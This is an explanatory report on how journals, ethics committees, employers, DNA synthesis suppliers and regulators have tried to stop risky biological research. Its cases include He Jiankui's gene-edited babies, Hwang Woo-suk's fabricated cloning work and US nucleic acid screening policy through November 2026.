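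### He Jiankui's unpublished paper

Journal editors refused to publish He Jiankui's paper on the birth of the edited twins. He had written it before his experiment became public and reportedly offered it to *Nature* and to *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. In early 2019, *The CRISPR Journal* retracted an essay by He and colleagues on the ethics of editing embryos, soon after publishing it.

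The experiment became public anyway. In November 2018 journalists broke the story, He Jiankui described the births in online videos, and days later he presented his data at the summit in Hong Kong. In December 2019 *MIT Technology Review* printed excerpts from the unpublished manuscript with comments from specialists who had read it. His data did not support the success he had claimed. The specialists pointed out that the edits had not reproduced the natural mutation known to protect people against HIV, and that the embryos might have contained a mixture of differently edited cells.

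Editors seldom explain a rejection, so it is hard to say how much ethics or weak science decided the matter. Either would have been reason enough. The refusal denied He a respectable publication, but by then he had received more attention than any journal could have given him, much of it hostile, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The refusal also meant that, for a year, most scientists who wanted to judge what he had done to the twins had only his slides and public statements. The excerpts were more useful as a warning than as a guide, and a journal could have published them with the same criticism attached, but that would have given He part of the credit he wanted.

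### How often do editors say no?

Firm numbers are scarce because rejections are confidential and authors who cut a paper at an editor's request have no reason to disclose it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* concludes that journals faced with worrying gain-of-function papers have "almost always opted for full publication". Editors usually ask the authors for more detail on their safety measures and often add an editorial on the value of the research. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* mentions several cases in which editors persuaded authors to remove or modify details. Enemark cites a survey of 127 journal editors in 27 countries. Daniel Patrone and colleagues predicted from it that editors would be reluctant to withhold papers without a practical way to get the information to responsible researchers.

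Large publishers have procedures for papers that could be misused. Springer Nature, for example, asks authors in the life sciences to declare such work, and its editors can consult security specialists, though the editor makes the final decision. A low rate of refusal might mean that dangerous papers are rare, that authors remove sensitive details before submitting, or that editors miss the dangerous ones. The available evidence isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

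### Refusal as a deterrent

A journal's refusal to publish might discourage future experiments even when it comes too late to stop the current one. Van der Bruggen calls publications essential to scientists today, and a young virologist who expected no journal to take a certain kind of paper would probably choose another project. But refusals can deter only scientists who expect them, and past cases give scientists little reason to. Nobody has documented a researcher dropping an experiment for fear that journals would reject the result, although such a decision would leave little evidence.

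The threat of rejection is weaker still because researchers can publish elsewhere. When Canadian researchers synthesised horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox, *Science* and *Nature Communications* turned their paper down. *Science*'s editor said that it offered too little new biology to justify the burden of handling its security risks. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after its own committee had judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Scientists can also post a manuscript on a preprint server, which makes papers public before peer review. The biology server bioRxiv, which opened in 2013, after the H5N1 dispute, screens submissions for biosecurity risks, but authors it rejects can still post their papers on a personal website. Researchers get less credit for publishing in these outlets than in *Nature*, so a refusal by the leading journals still penalises them,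 but it does much less to keep the technical details private.

The threat also affects only people who want academic credit. A company may prefer to keep its methods secret, a government weapons programme certainly would, and someone who wants fame can go to the press instead.

The biosecurity board itself thought the manuscript stage was too late. In its March 2012 report, it urged funders and institutions to identify dangerous research early and manage it as it proceeds. When the argument over publication began, Fouchier's project had passed its safety checks years earlier, and nobody had accused him of breaking a rule. Under a new American policy dated 29 March 2012, federal agencies had to review the work they funded on certain dangerous pathogens for possible misuse. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences wanted a permanent commission that scientists could consult at any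 point in a project. The Dutch government declined in October 2014, saying its export-control and biosecurity offices already had the expertise.

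## Can ethics committees and employers stop a determined researcher?

An ethics committee can stop researchers who ask for its permission and accept a refusal, but it has very little power over someone who forges the permission or never asks for it. An employer can do more, because it can inspect a laboratory and dismiss its head. In the best-known cases, however, employers acted only after journalists had made the research public. When He Jiankui's university dismissed him, two children whose genomes he had edited had already been born, and a woman was pregnant with a third.

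### How ethics review works

In most countries, an institution that does research on people must have a committee to approve each study in advance and monitor it, as *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy* explains. American rules require at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. The Chinese rules that took effect in 2016 required at least seven, from fields such as medicine, ethics and law, with some from outside the institution. Many members work for the hospital or university whose projects they review.

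An ethics committee works mostly from documents. A researcher submits a study plan, evidence that the study is safe enough to try, and the volunteers' consent form. Members can ask for changes or more evidence before they vote. Once they approve a study, they depend largely on the researcher to report its progress and to tell them promptly if anyone is harmed.

This arrangement works for its usual purpose of correcting honest researchers who have underestimated a risk or written an unclear consent form, but it is poorly suited to catching fraud. Committee members have no laboratory in which to repeat a safety test, and they can't review a study they don't know about.

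### He Jiankui's money and position

He Jiankui trained in physics and biophysics, worked at Stanford, and joined the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen in 2012. *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’ behind the world’s first gene-edited babies* (Cohen, 2019) reports that a city programme to attract scientists gave him about $6 million in start-up funding. He founded a company to sell gene-sequencing machines, and in 2017 he won a place in a prestigious national talent programme. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) counts at least seven genetics companies that he owned or held a significant share in.

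Official investigators concluded that he had paid for the embryo experiment himself. If so, no outside funder had to approve it. But *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment* notes that his financial connections and institutional support remain unclear.

### A form with seven signatures

In March 2017 He Jiankui applied to HarMoniCare, a women's and children's hospital in Shenzhen, for ethical approval. The approval form had seven signatures. Cohen found that the committee's chairman, a hospital administrator, had once been a director of He's sequencing company.

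After the experiment became public, the hospital denied that its committee had ever met to discuss it and said it suspected the signatures were forged. Investigators from Guangdong agreed in January 2019 that He had used forged ethics documents, according to the National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019). In August 2019, Cohen objected that the authorities had released no proof. At the trial in December, prosecutors presented evidence of the forgery and all three defendants pleaded guilty, Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reported. But the court sat in closed session, according to JURIST's *Chinese gene-editing scientists convicted of illegal medical practice* (2019), so outsiders still can't check the evidence. Either the signatures were forged and the committee never had a chance to refuse,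 or they were real and a committee led by He's former business associate approved the experiment.

He Jiankui's team also had healthy people give blood in the husbands' place, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* says many of the technicians and obstetricians probably did not know what the study was. Chen and colleagues report that the consent form called the project AIDS vaccine research, and that He Jiankui did not tell the couples that washing the sperm, which his team did anyway, would have protected the children from their fathers' infection. Eight couples enrolled and one dropped out. Two women became pregnant and gave birth to three children.

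### The people who knew

He Jiankui did not keep his plans very secret. His publicist, Ryan Ferrell, later listed about sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected what he was doing. They included prominent scientists in China and the United States and, according to Cohen, at least one Chinese politician.

Several scientists who knew about He Jiankui's experiment objected, but only to him. In January 2018 Matthew Porteus, a Stanford physician who had helped write an American report on genome editing, spent more than half an hour telling He why the experiment was wrong, then assumed he had talked him out of it. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He's company, learned of the first pregnancy that April. Mello warned that He was risking the child's health and asked not to "be kept in the loop". Stephen Quake, He's former supervisor at Stanford, said he had discouraged the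 experiment and, when He ignored him, urged him to get the proper approvals. That advice relied on the review system to deal with the problem.

*Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) reports that scientists who later spoke about their silence over He Jiankui's work defended it partly by saying they had been unsure of his intentions. They also had no obvious place to report him, since most of them lived outside China and may not have known which Chinese authority was responsible. A scientist who reveals a colleague's private messages also risks becoming known as a troublemaker. *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude et al., 2020) proposes an international body to receive such reports.

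Chen and colleagues argue that the scientists had a professional duty to speak and that an early warning could have prevented the births. The timing supports them. When Porteus objected, one attempt to implant an edited embryo had already failed, and He did not tell his confidants of a pregnancy until three months later. Publicity later closed the study within days, so a warning to the right official in January might have closed it in time. But it might have achieved nothing, especially if local officials already knew and approved.

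### Exposure and punishment

A journal's rule on registering clinical trials did more to expose He Jiankui than the later refusal to publish his paper. *Nature* requires authors to register any clinical trial in a public database before they submit a paper on it. He Jiankui broke this rule by registering late, posting a description of his trial in a Chinese registry on 8 November 2018, after the twins' birth. A reporter for MIT Technology Review found the description and published the story on 25 November.

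On 29 November the Chinese government ordered He Jiankui's team to stop work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018). His university said it had not known about the project and pointed out that he had been on unpaid leave since February. It dismissed him on 21 January 2019, the day the provincial findings came out.

On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. It convicted him and two other defendants of practising medicine illegally, because none of them was a qualified doctor. The other two, Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, worked at separate medical institutions in Guangdong. Zhang received two years and Qin a suspended sentence of 18 months. Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research* reports that the authorities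 also barred He for life from work in reproductive technology and banned him from applying for research funding. Chinese scientists expected the punishments to deter others.

### Who could have stopped him?

The fertility clinic had the best chance of stopping He Jiankui. He was not a doctor, and he could not create or implant an embryo without trained staff and a clinic's equipment. But a clinic can control access only if its staff enforce the rules, and he needed just a few of them to cooperate. The court convicted two people who did. A manager who telephoned the HarMoniCare committee to confirm its approval might have uncovered the forgery, but the system let a researcher deliver proof of his own approval from one institution to another.

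His university could have asked why a biophysicist was recruiting couples for fertility treatment. He held the first consent meeting in one of its conference rooms in June 2017. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions* concludes that neither the university nor the hospital effectively reviewed the trial beforehand or supervised it while it ran. The threat of dismissal would probably have done little to deter him anyway, because he had his own companies and wealth and hoped the experiment would make him famous.

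The Chinese guidelines he broke dated from 2003 and carried no real penalties. Some officials also had reason to be lenient. According to Chen and colleagues, the state rewarded scientists for being first in the world. *People's Daily Online* celebrated the births as a historic breakthrough, then deleted the article once the criticism began.

### Hwang Woo-suk's eggs and data

South Korea had been through a comparable scandal over cloning. Hwang Woo-suk, a veterinary scientist at Seoul National University, claimed in *Science* in 2004 to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. In 2005 he claimed eleven more cell lines, matched to patients. His claims about research cloning made him a national hero, but the cells he described did not exist.

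The committees that approved Hwang's work had examined plans and consent forms. They were not responsible for checking whether the results were genuine, and they also missed how he obtained human eggs. Two junior members of his laboratory had donated eggs, and other women had been paid for theirs. A young researcher can hardly give free consent when the man who wants her eggs also controls her career. *Nature* raised the matter in May 2004 after one of the two told its reporter that she had donated, but she then retracted this and Hwang denied it. He admitted the donations only in November 2005.

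A former member of the laboratory exposed Hwang by going to *PD Notebook*, an investigative programme on the broadcaster MBC. Many South Koreans sided with him, and advertisers withdrew from the programme. Then young scientists on a web forum noticed that his 2005 paper used duplicate images for supposedly different cells. The university investigated and reported in January 2006 that he had fabricated the main results of both papers. It also found that his team had collected more than 2,000 eggs, while the papers had reported 427.

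*Science* retracted the papers, the university dismissed Hwang, and the health ministry withdrew his permission for research on human embryos. In 2009 a court gave him a suspended prison sentence for embezzlement and for buying eggs. After his dismissal he moved to a privately supported foundation, where he cloned dogs. When the foundation applied in 2008 to resume work on cloned human embryos, the ministry refused. He had lost his laboratory when the university dismissed him, but he still had backers, so keeping him out of human cloning required a separate refusal by the government.

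### Denis Rebrikov asks first

In June 2019, while He Jiankui awaited trial, the Russian molecular biologist Denis Rebrikov told *Nature* that he wanted to implant edited embryos too. Rebrikov worked at a large state centre for obstetrics and fertility treatment in Moscow, so he probably had access to most of what he needed. He first planned to edit the same gene as He Jiankui, but for mothers with HIV. Rebrikov later turned to an inherited form of deafness and looked for couples in which both partners had it.

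Unlike He Jiankui, Rebrikov announced his plans in advance and said he would not implant an edited embryo without official approval. In October 2019 the Russian health ministry said the birth of edited children would be premature. Rebrikov continued laboratory research, and there is no public evidence that he ever implanted an edited embryo.

This is fairly good evidence that a refusal can stop someone with both the motive and the means. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that he had been ready to proceed. He was still testing the method's safety in 2019, and it is unclear whether he ever filed a complete application for the ministry to reject. The scandal in China had also put officials on guard. Even so, a researcher who asks permission gives the authorities time to refuse before there is a pregnancy. He Jiankui gave them no such opportunity, and by the time they could act, they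 could do little except punish him.

### China's stricter rules and a death in Shanghai

China began tightening its rules within months of the scandal. Regulations from 2019 on human genetic material allowed the government to stop unauthorised work, impose fines and ban scientists from their field for up to five years, or in some cases for life, according to the South China Morning Post's *China tightens rules on genetic research*. The government also set up a national ethics commission and in 2021 made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

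Two sets of measures changed ethics review in 2023. The first extended the rules for medical research on people beyond hospitals to universities and research institutes. The second required outside experts to review some riskier projects, including laboratory research that alters human embryos, after the institution's own committee had approved them. Caixin Global (2024) reported that in July 2024 a subcommittee of the national commission issued a guideline that bans all clinical research on editing reproductive cells. The guideline also lists conditions under which such research might one day go ahead, including proven safety and "broad social consensus".

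A second reviewer makes it harder for a researcher to rely on one friendly committee or one forged form, but it doesn't make the first committee more careful. On 2 January 2025 the ethics committee of Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai approved a non-heritable gene-editing treatment for a six-year-old girl with a rare developmental disorder. City News Service's *Shanghai Dismisses Researchers After Probe Into Child's Death in Gene Therapy Study* (2026) reports that city investigators found the committee had asked for more material and approved the study without receiving it. They also found that tests on monkeys in February had produced warning signs, which the laboratory team did not promptly pass on to the doctor in charge. The girl received the injection on 24 March and died a week later.

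This committee was real and had the authority to refuse the study. It approved the study on thin evidence, and nobody showed it the later results that might have changed its members' minds. The hospital had used a route that required no approval from national regulators, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026). The hospital later paid a modest fine to a local health authority.

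The death remained secret until July 2026, when *Science* and Retraction Watch's *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* (2026) revealed it. In November the Shanghai authorities announced the dismissal of two researchers and barred them from science programmes for five years. They also disciplined hospital officials responsible for ethics review, which gives other committees a reason to insist on seeing the evidence. According to Haseltine's *2 Deaths In China Reopen Gene Therapy Debates*, a new regulation limits researcher-led trials to leading hospitals and requires safety tests to be completed first.

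### He Jiankui after prison

He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and soon returned to gene editing. Chinese bioethicists asked the authorities to bar him from all experiments on people, accusing him of giving patients false hope, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ban He Jiankui, creator of gene-edited babies, from experimenting on people*.

In January 2026 he told the *New York Times* that he had a laboratory in Beijing, where he was working only with mice, on Alzheimer's disease and a muscle-wasting disorder. Vesti.bg's *Китайският д-р Франкенщайн* (2026), a Bulgarian account of the interview, adds that he lived at a government-backed research centre and that a sponsor he would not name paid for his flat and a bodyguard. He also said a state-funded medical academy in Shenzhen had offered him a job. He is therefore far from fully excluded from Chinese science. But the authorities have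 taken his passport, which makes it hard for him to find a fertility clinic abroad, and any clinic in China that worked with him would be helping him break a lifetime ban.

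## Can suppliers of materials and equipment enforce a limit?

Suppliers can keep a dangerous material away from people who have no good reason to want it, as long as rival suppliers refuse them too. They can do much less about an established scientist with a risky plan, who will usually pass their checks.

Suppliers have two advantages over editors and funders. A company that makes DNA to order sees the request before the experiment begins, whereas an editor sees the manuscript afterwards. A laboratory financed by investors can ignore the funding agencies, but it still has to get its materials from someone.

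### Who may hold a dangerous pathogen

In 1995 an American with ties to white-supremacist groups bought plague bacteria by post. Possessing the bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating transfers of the most dangerous pathogens, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it extended the rules to anyone who possesses such pathogens.

Under the Select Agent Program, the Secretaries of Health and Agriculture list the pathogens and toxins that pose a severe threat. Anyone who produces, possesses, transfers or uses one needs government authorisation, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Laboratories must register and accept inspections, and the FBI checks staff who will have access. Unregistered possession is punishable by up to five years in prison. The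 programme applies regardless of who funds a laboratory, so it covers private companies that the July 2026 funding policy can't control.

This kind of control works best when a pathogen has to come from an existing stock or an infected animal. The synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 weakened the assumption that it must. Scientists already knew much about rebuilding viruses, but Epstein and colleagues explain that the experiment changed the policy debate because it started from sequence data and DNA that anyone could buy, with no live virus. Eckard Wimmer, who led the work, said he meant it as a warning.

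The government now treats the genomes of some listed viruses as select agents in their own right. In 2004 Congress also made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, with a sentence of 25 years to life. It defined the virus so broadly that the ban arguably covered the harmless relative used as a vaccine, and in 2006 the government's biosecurity board recommended repeal. But an inspector who visits registered laboratories won't come across an unregistered buyer of synthetic DNA, so the company that takes the order has a better chance of spotting one.

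### How a company screens a DNA order

Many laboratories buy their DNA instead of making it. A scientist sends a supplier the desired sequence, written in the four letters that stand for DNA's building blocks, or nucleotides, and the finished molecule arrives by post. A typical gene is a thousand or more nucleotides long. Synthesis screening means checking both the order and the person who placed it, usually in four steps:

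1. **Sequence check.** Software compares the order with databases of known sequences. Under the American guidance of 2010, an order needs a closer look if its best match is a regulated pathogen or toxin.
2. **Customer check.** The company confirms who the customer is, consults government lists of people and organisations barred from trade, and looks for warning signs such as an odd method of payment.
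3. **Follow-up.** A specialist reviews any worrying match, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. If the concern remains, the company asks about the customer's institution and the purpose of the work.
4. **Decision.** The company fills the order or refuses it, and it may report a suspicious customer to the FBI. It keeps records for several years.

The follow-up is the hardest step to standardise. Jason Gammack, chief executive of the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, admits in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that deciding whether someone has a legitimate reason for an order can depend on subjective judgement. A university virologist is easy to verify, but a new company with three employees and no publications may be just as legitimate and have less evidence to prove it.

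### The suppliers' own rules

Companies that sell DNA began to screen orders before any government asked them to. They feared that an attack with purchased DNA would ruin the industry, and they wanted to influence any law that followed. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter bought a short piece of smallpox DNA, chosen to be harmless, and found that many companies did not check their orders or checked them only sometimes.

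Competition soon threatened to weaken these voluntary checks. In 2009 a German trade group was finishing a code of conduct that required a human expert to examine suspicious matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed instead that software alone compare each order with a selected list of worrying sequences, which the two firms would keep up to date. This would have been faster and cheaper but caught less. After critics objected, the firms withdrew their plan by September, and in November they joined three others to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members promised to screen every gene order, have an expert review possible matches to pathogens, and keep records for eight years.

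The Department of Health and Human Services published draft guidance eight days later and the final version in October 2010. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes the guidance as the first national guidance of its kind. The department recommended much the same procedure as the consortium but did not make it compulsory. It also declined to supply a database of dangerous sequences, because there were then no objective criteria for choosing sequences beyond the lists of regulated organisms. A 2015 review from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that most suppliers followed the guidance anyway. Independent tests have since found voluntary screening unreliable, although the consortium called one of the best-known tests misleading.

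Gammack supports mandatory screening because firms that screen can lose business to competitors that don't. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a paying customer. If two firms sell the same gene at the same price, but only one pays an expert to review flagged orders, the other can deliver sooner or cut its price. It may also accept a suspicious customer the careful firm refuses, in which case the careful firm loses a sale without making anyone safer. Falling prices have made this worse. Software has made comparing sequences cheap, but expert review is still expensive and takes up a growing share of the cost of an order.

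Large manufacturers also have a commercial interest in mandatory screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), by two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, warns that big suppliers can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, so badly designed rules could protect them from competition. Free screening software from two non-profit projects, SecureDNA and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, should reduce that risk. Gammack's basic point holds even if self-interest may be behind it, because a refusal does little good if the customer can buy from another supplier.

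### The 2024 framework and its suspension

In 2023 the health department widened its guidance to cover shorter sequences, RNA, and the makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory produce its own DNA. HHS (2023) still only recommended these practices. That October, President Biden's executive order on AI called for stronger measures, partly because of concern that AI could help people misuse biology.

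In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that required researchers with federal life-science money to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed its screening rules. It revised the framework that September. The government was using its funding of buyers to influence suppliers, which it expected to adopt the rules to keep those customers.

The framework relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. Biden's order had required the Department of Homeland Security to develop a way to test them, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before the department had produced one.

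The first stage of the framework was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Executive Order 14292, which also restarted the policy on gain-of-function research, required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The health department's preparedness office posted a notice on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* saying agencies would do so, but they took eighteen months. In the meantime, Epstein and colleagues reported that researchers were confused about which rules applied. Some thought the 2023 guidance was back in force, and others thought the framework had cancelled it.

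Suppliers could keep screening without a federal rule, as many had for years, and it is unclear how many relaxed their checks. But a supplier that had put off investing in screening now had a reason to wait longer.

### The policy of 5 November 2026

The White House released the *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 5 November 2026. It requires recipients and subrecipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesisers, only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen orders of 50 nucleotides or more with a tool that the government has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit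 in Washington.

| Federal document | Who must comply | Length to screen for | Benchtop machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Nobody; advice to makers of double-stranded DNA | 200 nucleotides | Not covered |
| 2023 guidance | Nobody; advice to suppliers, customers and machine makers | 50 nucleotides | Advice to check buyers and build in screening |
| 2024 framework | Researchers with federal life-science money | 200, falling to 50 in October 2026 | Checks on buyers, with built-in screening due in October 2026 |
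| 2026 policy | Researchers with federal life-science money | 50 nucleotides | A verified screening tool must authorise each job |

A shorter threshold catches more but produces more false alarms, because a short sequence is more likely to resemble something dangerous by chance. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomed the policy but thinks the 50-nucleotide threshold leaves a gap and some key terms are vague. His comments appear in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*.

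Benchtop synthesisers are a particular problem for screening because customers can make DNA themselves instead of ordering it from a company that can examine every order. The machine's manufacturer deals with the customer only once, at the sale. The 2024 framework would have required manufacturers to build in screening from 13 October 2026 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2024). Under the new policy, a machine must refuse any job that a verified tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use, which extends the supplier's control beyond the sale. The Institute for Progress's *Securing benchtop DNA synthesizers* expects the machines to become more capable and easier to obtain, and proposes encryption methods that would allow central screening even of machines without an internet connection.

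The rule applies only to new machines, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out to *Science* that many older ones are already in laboratories. Their owners can make DNA without anyone's permission for as long as the machines keep working. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require them to.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, is responsible for much of the work. It must write the screening standards, verify the tools, and test tools and suppliers with simulated attacks. It must also maintain the list of dangerous sequences that the health department declined to provide in 2010. These measures improve substantially on self-attestation. But the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, doubts that the money will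 arrive in time, given the amount of work involved.

Agencies will phase the policy in over 340 days, with full implementation in October 2027. The penalties resemble those for gain-of-function research, where a whole institution can also be penalized for one researcher's violation. Universities will therefore probably route DNA purchases through central offices that know which suppliers qualify. A later administration could withdraw the policy, as the current one did with the 2024 framework.

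### Customers without federal money

The November policy uses federal money to make suppliers screen orders, so it does not directly bind privately funded customers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The share of DNA orders placed without federal funding could be quite different, since pharmaceutical companies and contract laboratories are among the largest buyers.

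Some private customers will be screened anyway. A supplier that wants university business needs certification, and it may find it simpler to screen everyone than to run two systems. Esvelt hopes companies will do this. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that nothing requires it, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost. Anyone a certified company turns away can look for such a supplier.

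The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S.3741) would close this gap. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in January 2026 with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make DNA suppliers screen their orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). It would cover every company that sells to American customers and test their compliance through audits and simulated attacks, according to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Mehta and Hopkins count its concrete enforcement mechanism among its main advances. Penalties on suppliers would change the competition that Gammack describes by giving firms a reason beyond their reputation to run the checks.

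The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. Support is unusually broad. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and DNA company executives in signing an open letter for compulsory screening (Foundation for American Innovation, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Neither bill has become law, less because of opposition than because Congress passes very little.

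California's Assembly Bill 1864, which Marc Berman introduced in February 2026, proposed similar requirements. Gammack credits California for acting but says customers could easily get around a patchwork of state rules. An industry group made a similar objection in 2021 to a Maryland bill, which its sponsors withdrew before a vote.

Other governments have proposed rules that don't depend on research funding, though so far none of the main examples is in force:

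- The United Kingdom published DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), which sets out what its science ministry expects of suppliers and customers but remains voluntary.
- The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would make screening compulsory for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027.
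- New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would also require screening, but it has stalled because the governing parties disagree about its rules on genetically modified organisms.

An American law requiring screening could affect suppliers in countries that have no rules of their own, because they would have to screen to sell in the United States. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States accounts for 30 to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and they think the law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. Some large Chinese suppliers, including BGI, already belong to the industry consortium. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Many suppliers are in countries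 that have not yet considered the issue, and those that sell only to nearby countries would lose no American sales by not screening.

### Recognised scientists

Synthesis screening is meant to keep dangerous sequences from people who should not have them, but it does not decide whether a qualified scientist should do a dangerous experiment. Fouchier and Kawaoka worked at respected institutions with public grants, so any supplier that asked about their legitimacy would have been satisfied. He Jiankui would probably have had no trouble either, because the tools for editing a human embryo are ordinary laboratory supplies and the gene he targeted is not on any list of pathogens.

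A supplier could ask for proof that an oversight committee had approved the specific project. It would then be enforcing the committee's decision, and it would need a way to detect forged approvals. DNA companies can recognise a dangerous sequence, but they have little expertise in judging whether an experiment is worth the risk.

People can also obtain or alter a pathogen without ordering its genome. Gronvall warned *Science* that researchers can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch, so she regards screening as only one of several necessary measures, alongside vaccines and hospital preparedness. Some sceptics call the screening requirements largely performative because they think research institutions' existing oversight already keeps the work safe. Others doubt that cheap synthetic DNA has added much to the danger, since building a working pathogen also takes practical skill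 that is hard to teach in writing. Screening still makes the task harder for the few people who have that skill. Epstein and colleagues expect that group to grow, and they think AI systems may lower the expertise needed.

### Human eggs and research cloning

Human eggs are scarcer than synthetic DNA, and nobody can manufacture them at scale. A donor takes hormones for about ten days so that a dozen or so eggs ripen together, and a doctor collects them with a needle. The hormones occasionally cause a dangerous reaction. Each batch therefore requires a donor and a clinic, and either can refuse.

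Cloning by somatic cell nuclear transfer can use up large numbers of eggs. Hwang Woo-suk's team collected more than 2,000 without producing the cloned stem cells he claimed, so a large supply did not guarantee success. The scandal over his work made other institutions more careful about how they obtained eggs.

In the United States, rules on payment made the shortage worse. The National Academies advised in 2005 that women who gave eggs for stem cell research should receive only their expenses, and California and Massachusetts wrote similar limits into law. But fertility clinics could pay donors thousands of dollars. Harvard researchers who began a cloning project in 2006 advertised for unpaid donors and found almost none. Britain let some women give eggs for research in return for cheaper fertility treatment.

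In 2009 New York's state stem cell board allowed researchers to use public money to pay egg donors. A team there obtained 270 eggs from 16 women and reported in 2011 that it could produce stem cells if it left the egg's own nucleus in place, but those cells carried an extra set of chromosomes. In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon, which also paid its donors, finally made stem cells from cloned human embryos. With an improved technique, the group needed only a few eggs for each line of cells in its best attempt.

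The shortage therefore delayed research cloning, probably by a few years at Harvard, but did not stop the field. Technical failure was at least as important, given what happened to Hwang's eggs. Demand for eggs also fell after 2007, when researchers in Japan and Wisconsin turned human skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells without using eggs. Many laboratories switched to this method because it was easier and avoided the ethical dispute. Ian Wilmut, who had led the team that cloned Dolly, gave up his plans to clone human embryos.

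Reproductive cloning has no such substitute, because a birth still requires an egg. A wealthy client could pay donors, as fertility clinics do, but would need a clinic to collect the eggs and transfer the embryos, and the clinic's doctors could lose their licences. Several groups are trying to grow human eggs from other cells. If they succeed, a cloner would no longer need donors, but would still need a woman willing to carry the pregnancy.

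## How did the United Kingdom's licensing of embryo research keep cloning within limits?

In the United Kingdom, creating a human embryo outside the body without a licence is a crime, and a single public body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), decides who gets a licence. The rule covers privately funded laboratories as well as publicly funded ones. The HFEA also licenses the fertility clinics whose help anyone trying to clone a person would need. It refused to allow cloning to produce a baby but let two teams clone embryos for research. Its control over cloned embryos lapsed once, for about nine weeks from November 2001, after a judge held that the law did not cover them.

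### From the Warnock report to the 1990 Act

In 1982, four years after the birth of the first "test-tube baby", the government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report recommended letting scientists study human embryos for up to 14 days, under the control of a new licensing body. In 1985 a bill to outlaw embryo research won its first main vote in the House of Commons by a wide margin, but it ran out of time. That year the Medical Research Council and the obstetricians' professional body set up a voluntary licensing authority, which gave researchers a few years to show that they could keep to Warnock's limits.

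In 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow embryo research. The law that followed was the world's first comprehensive national policy on the use of human embryos, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*.

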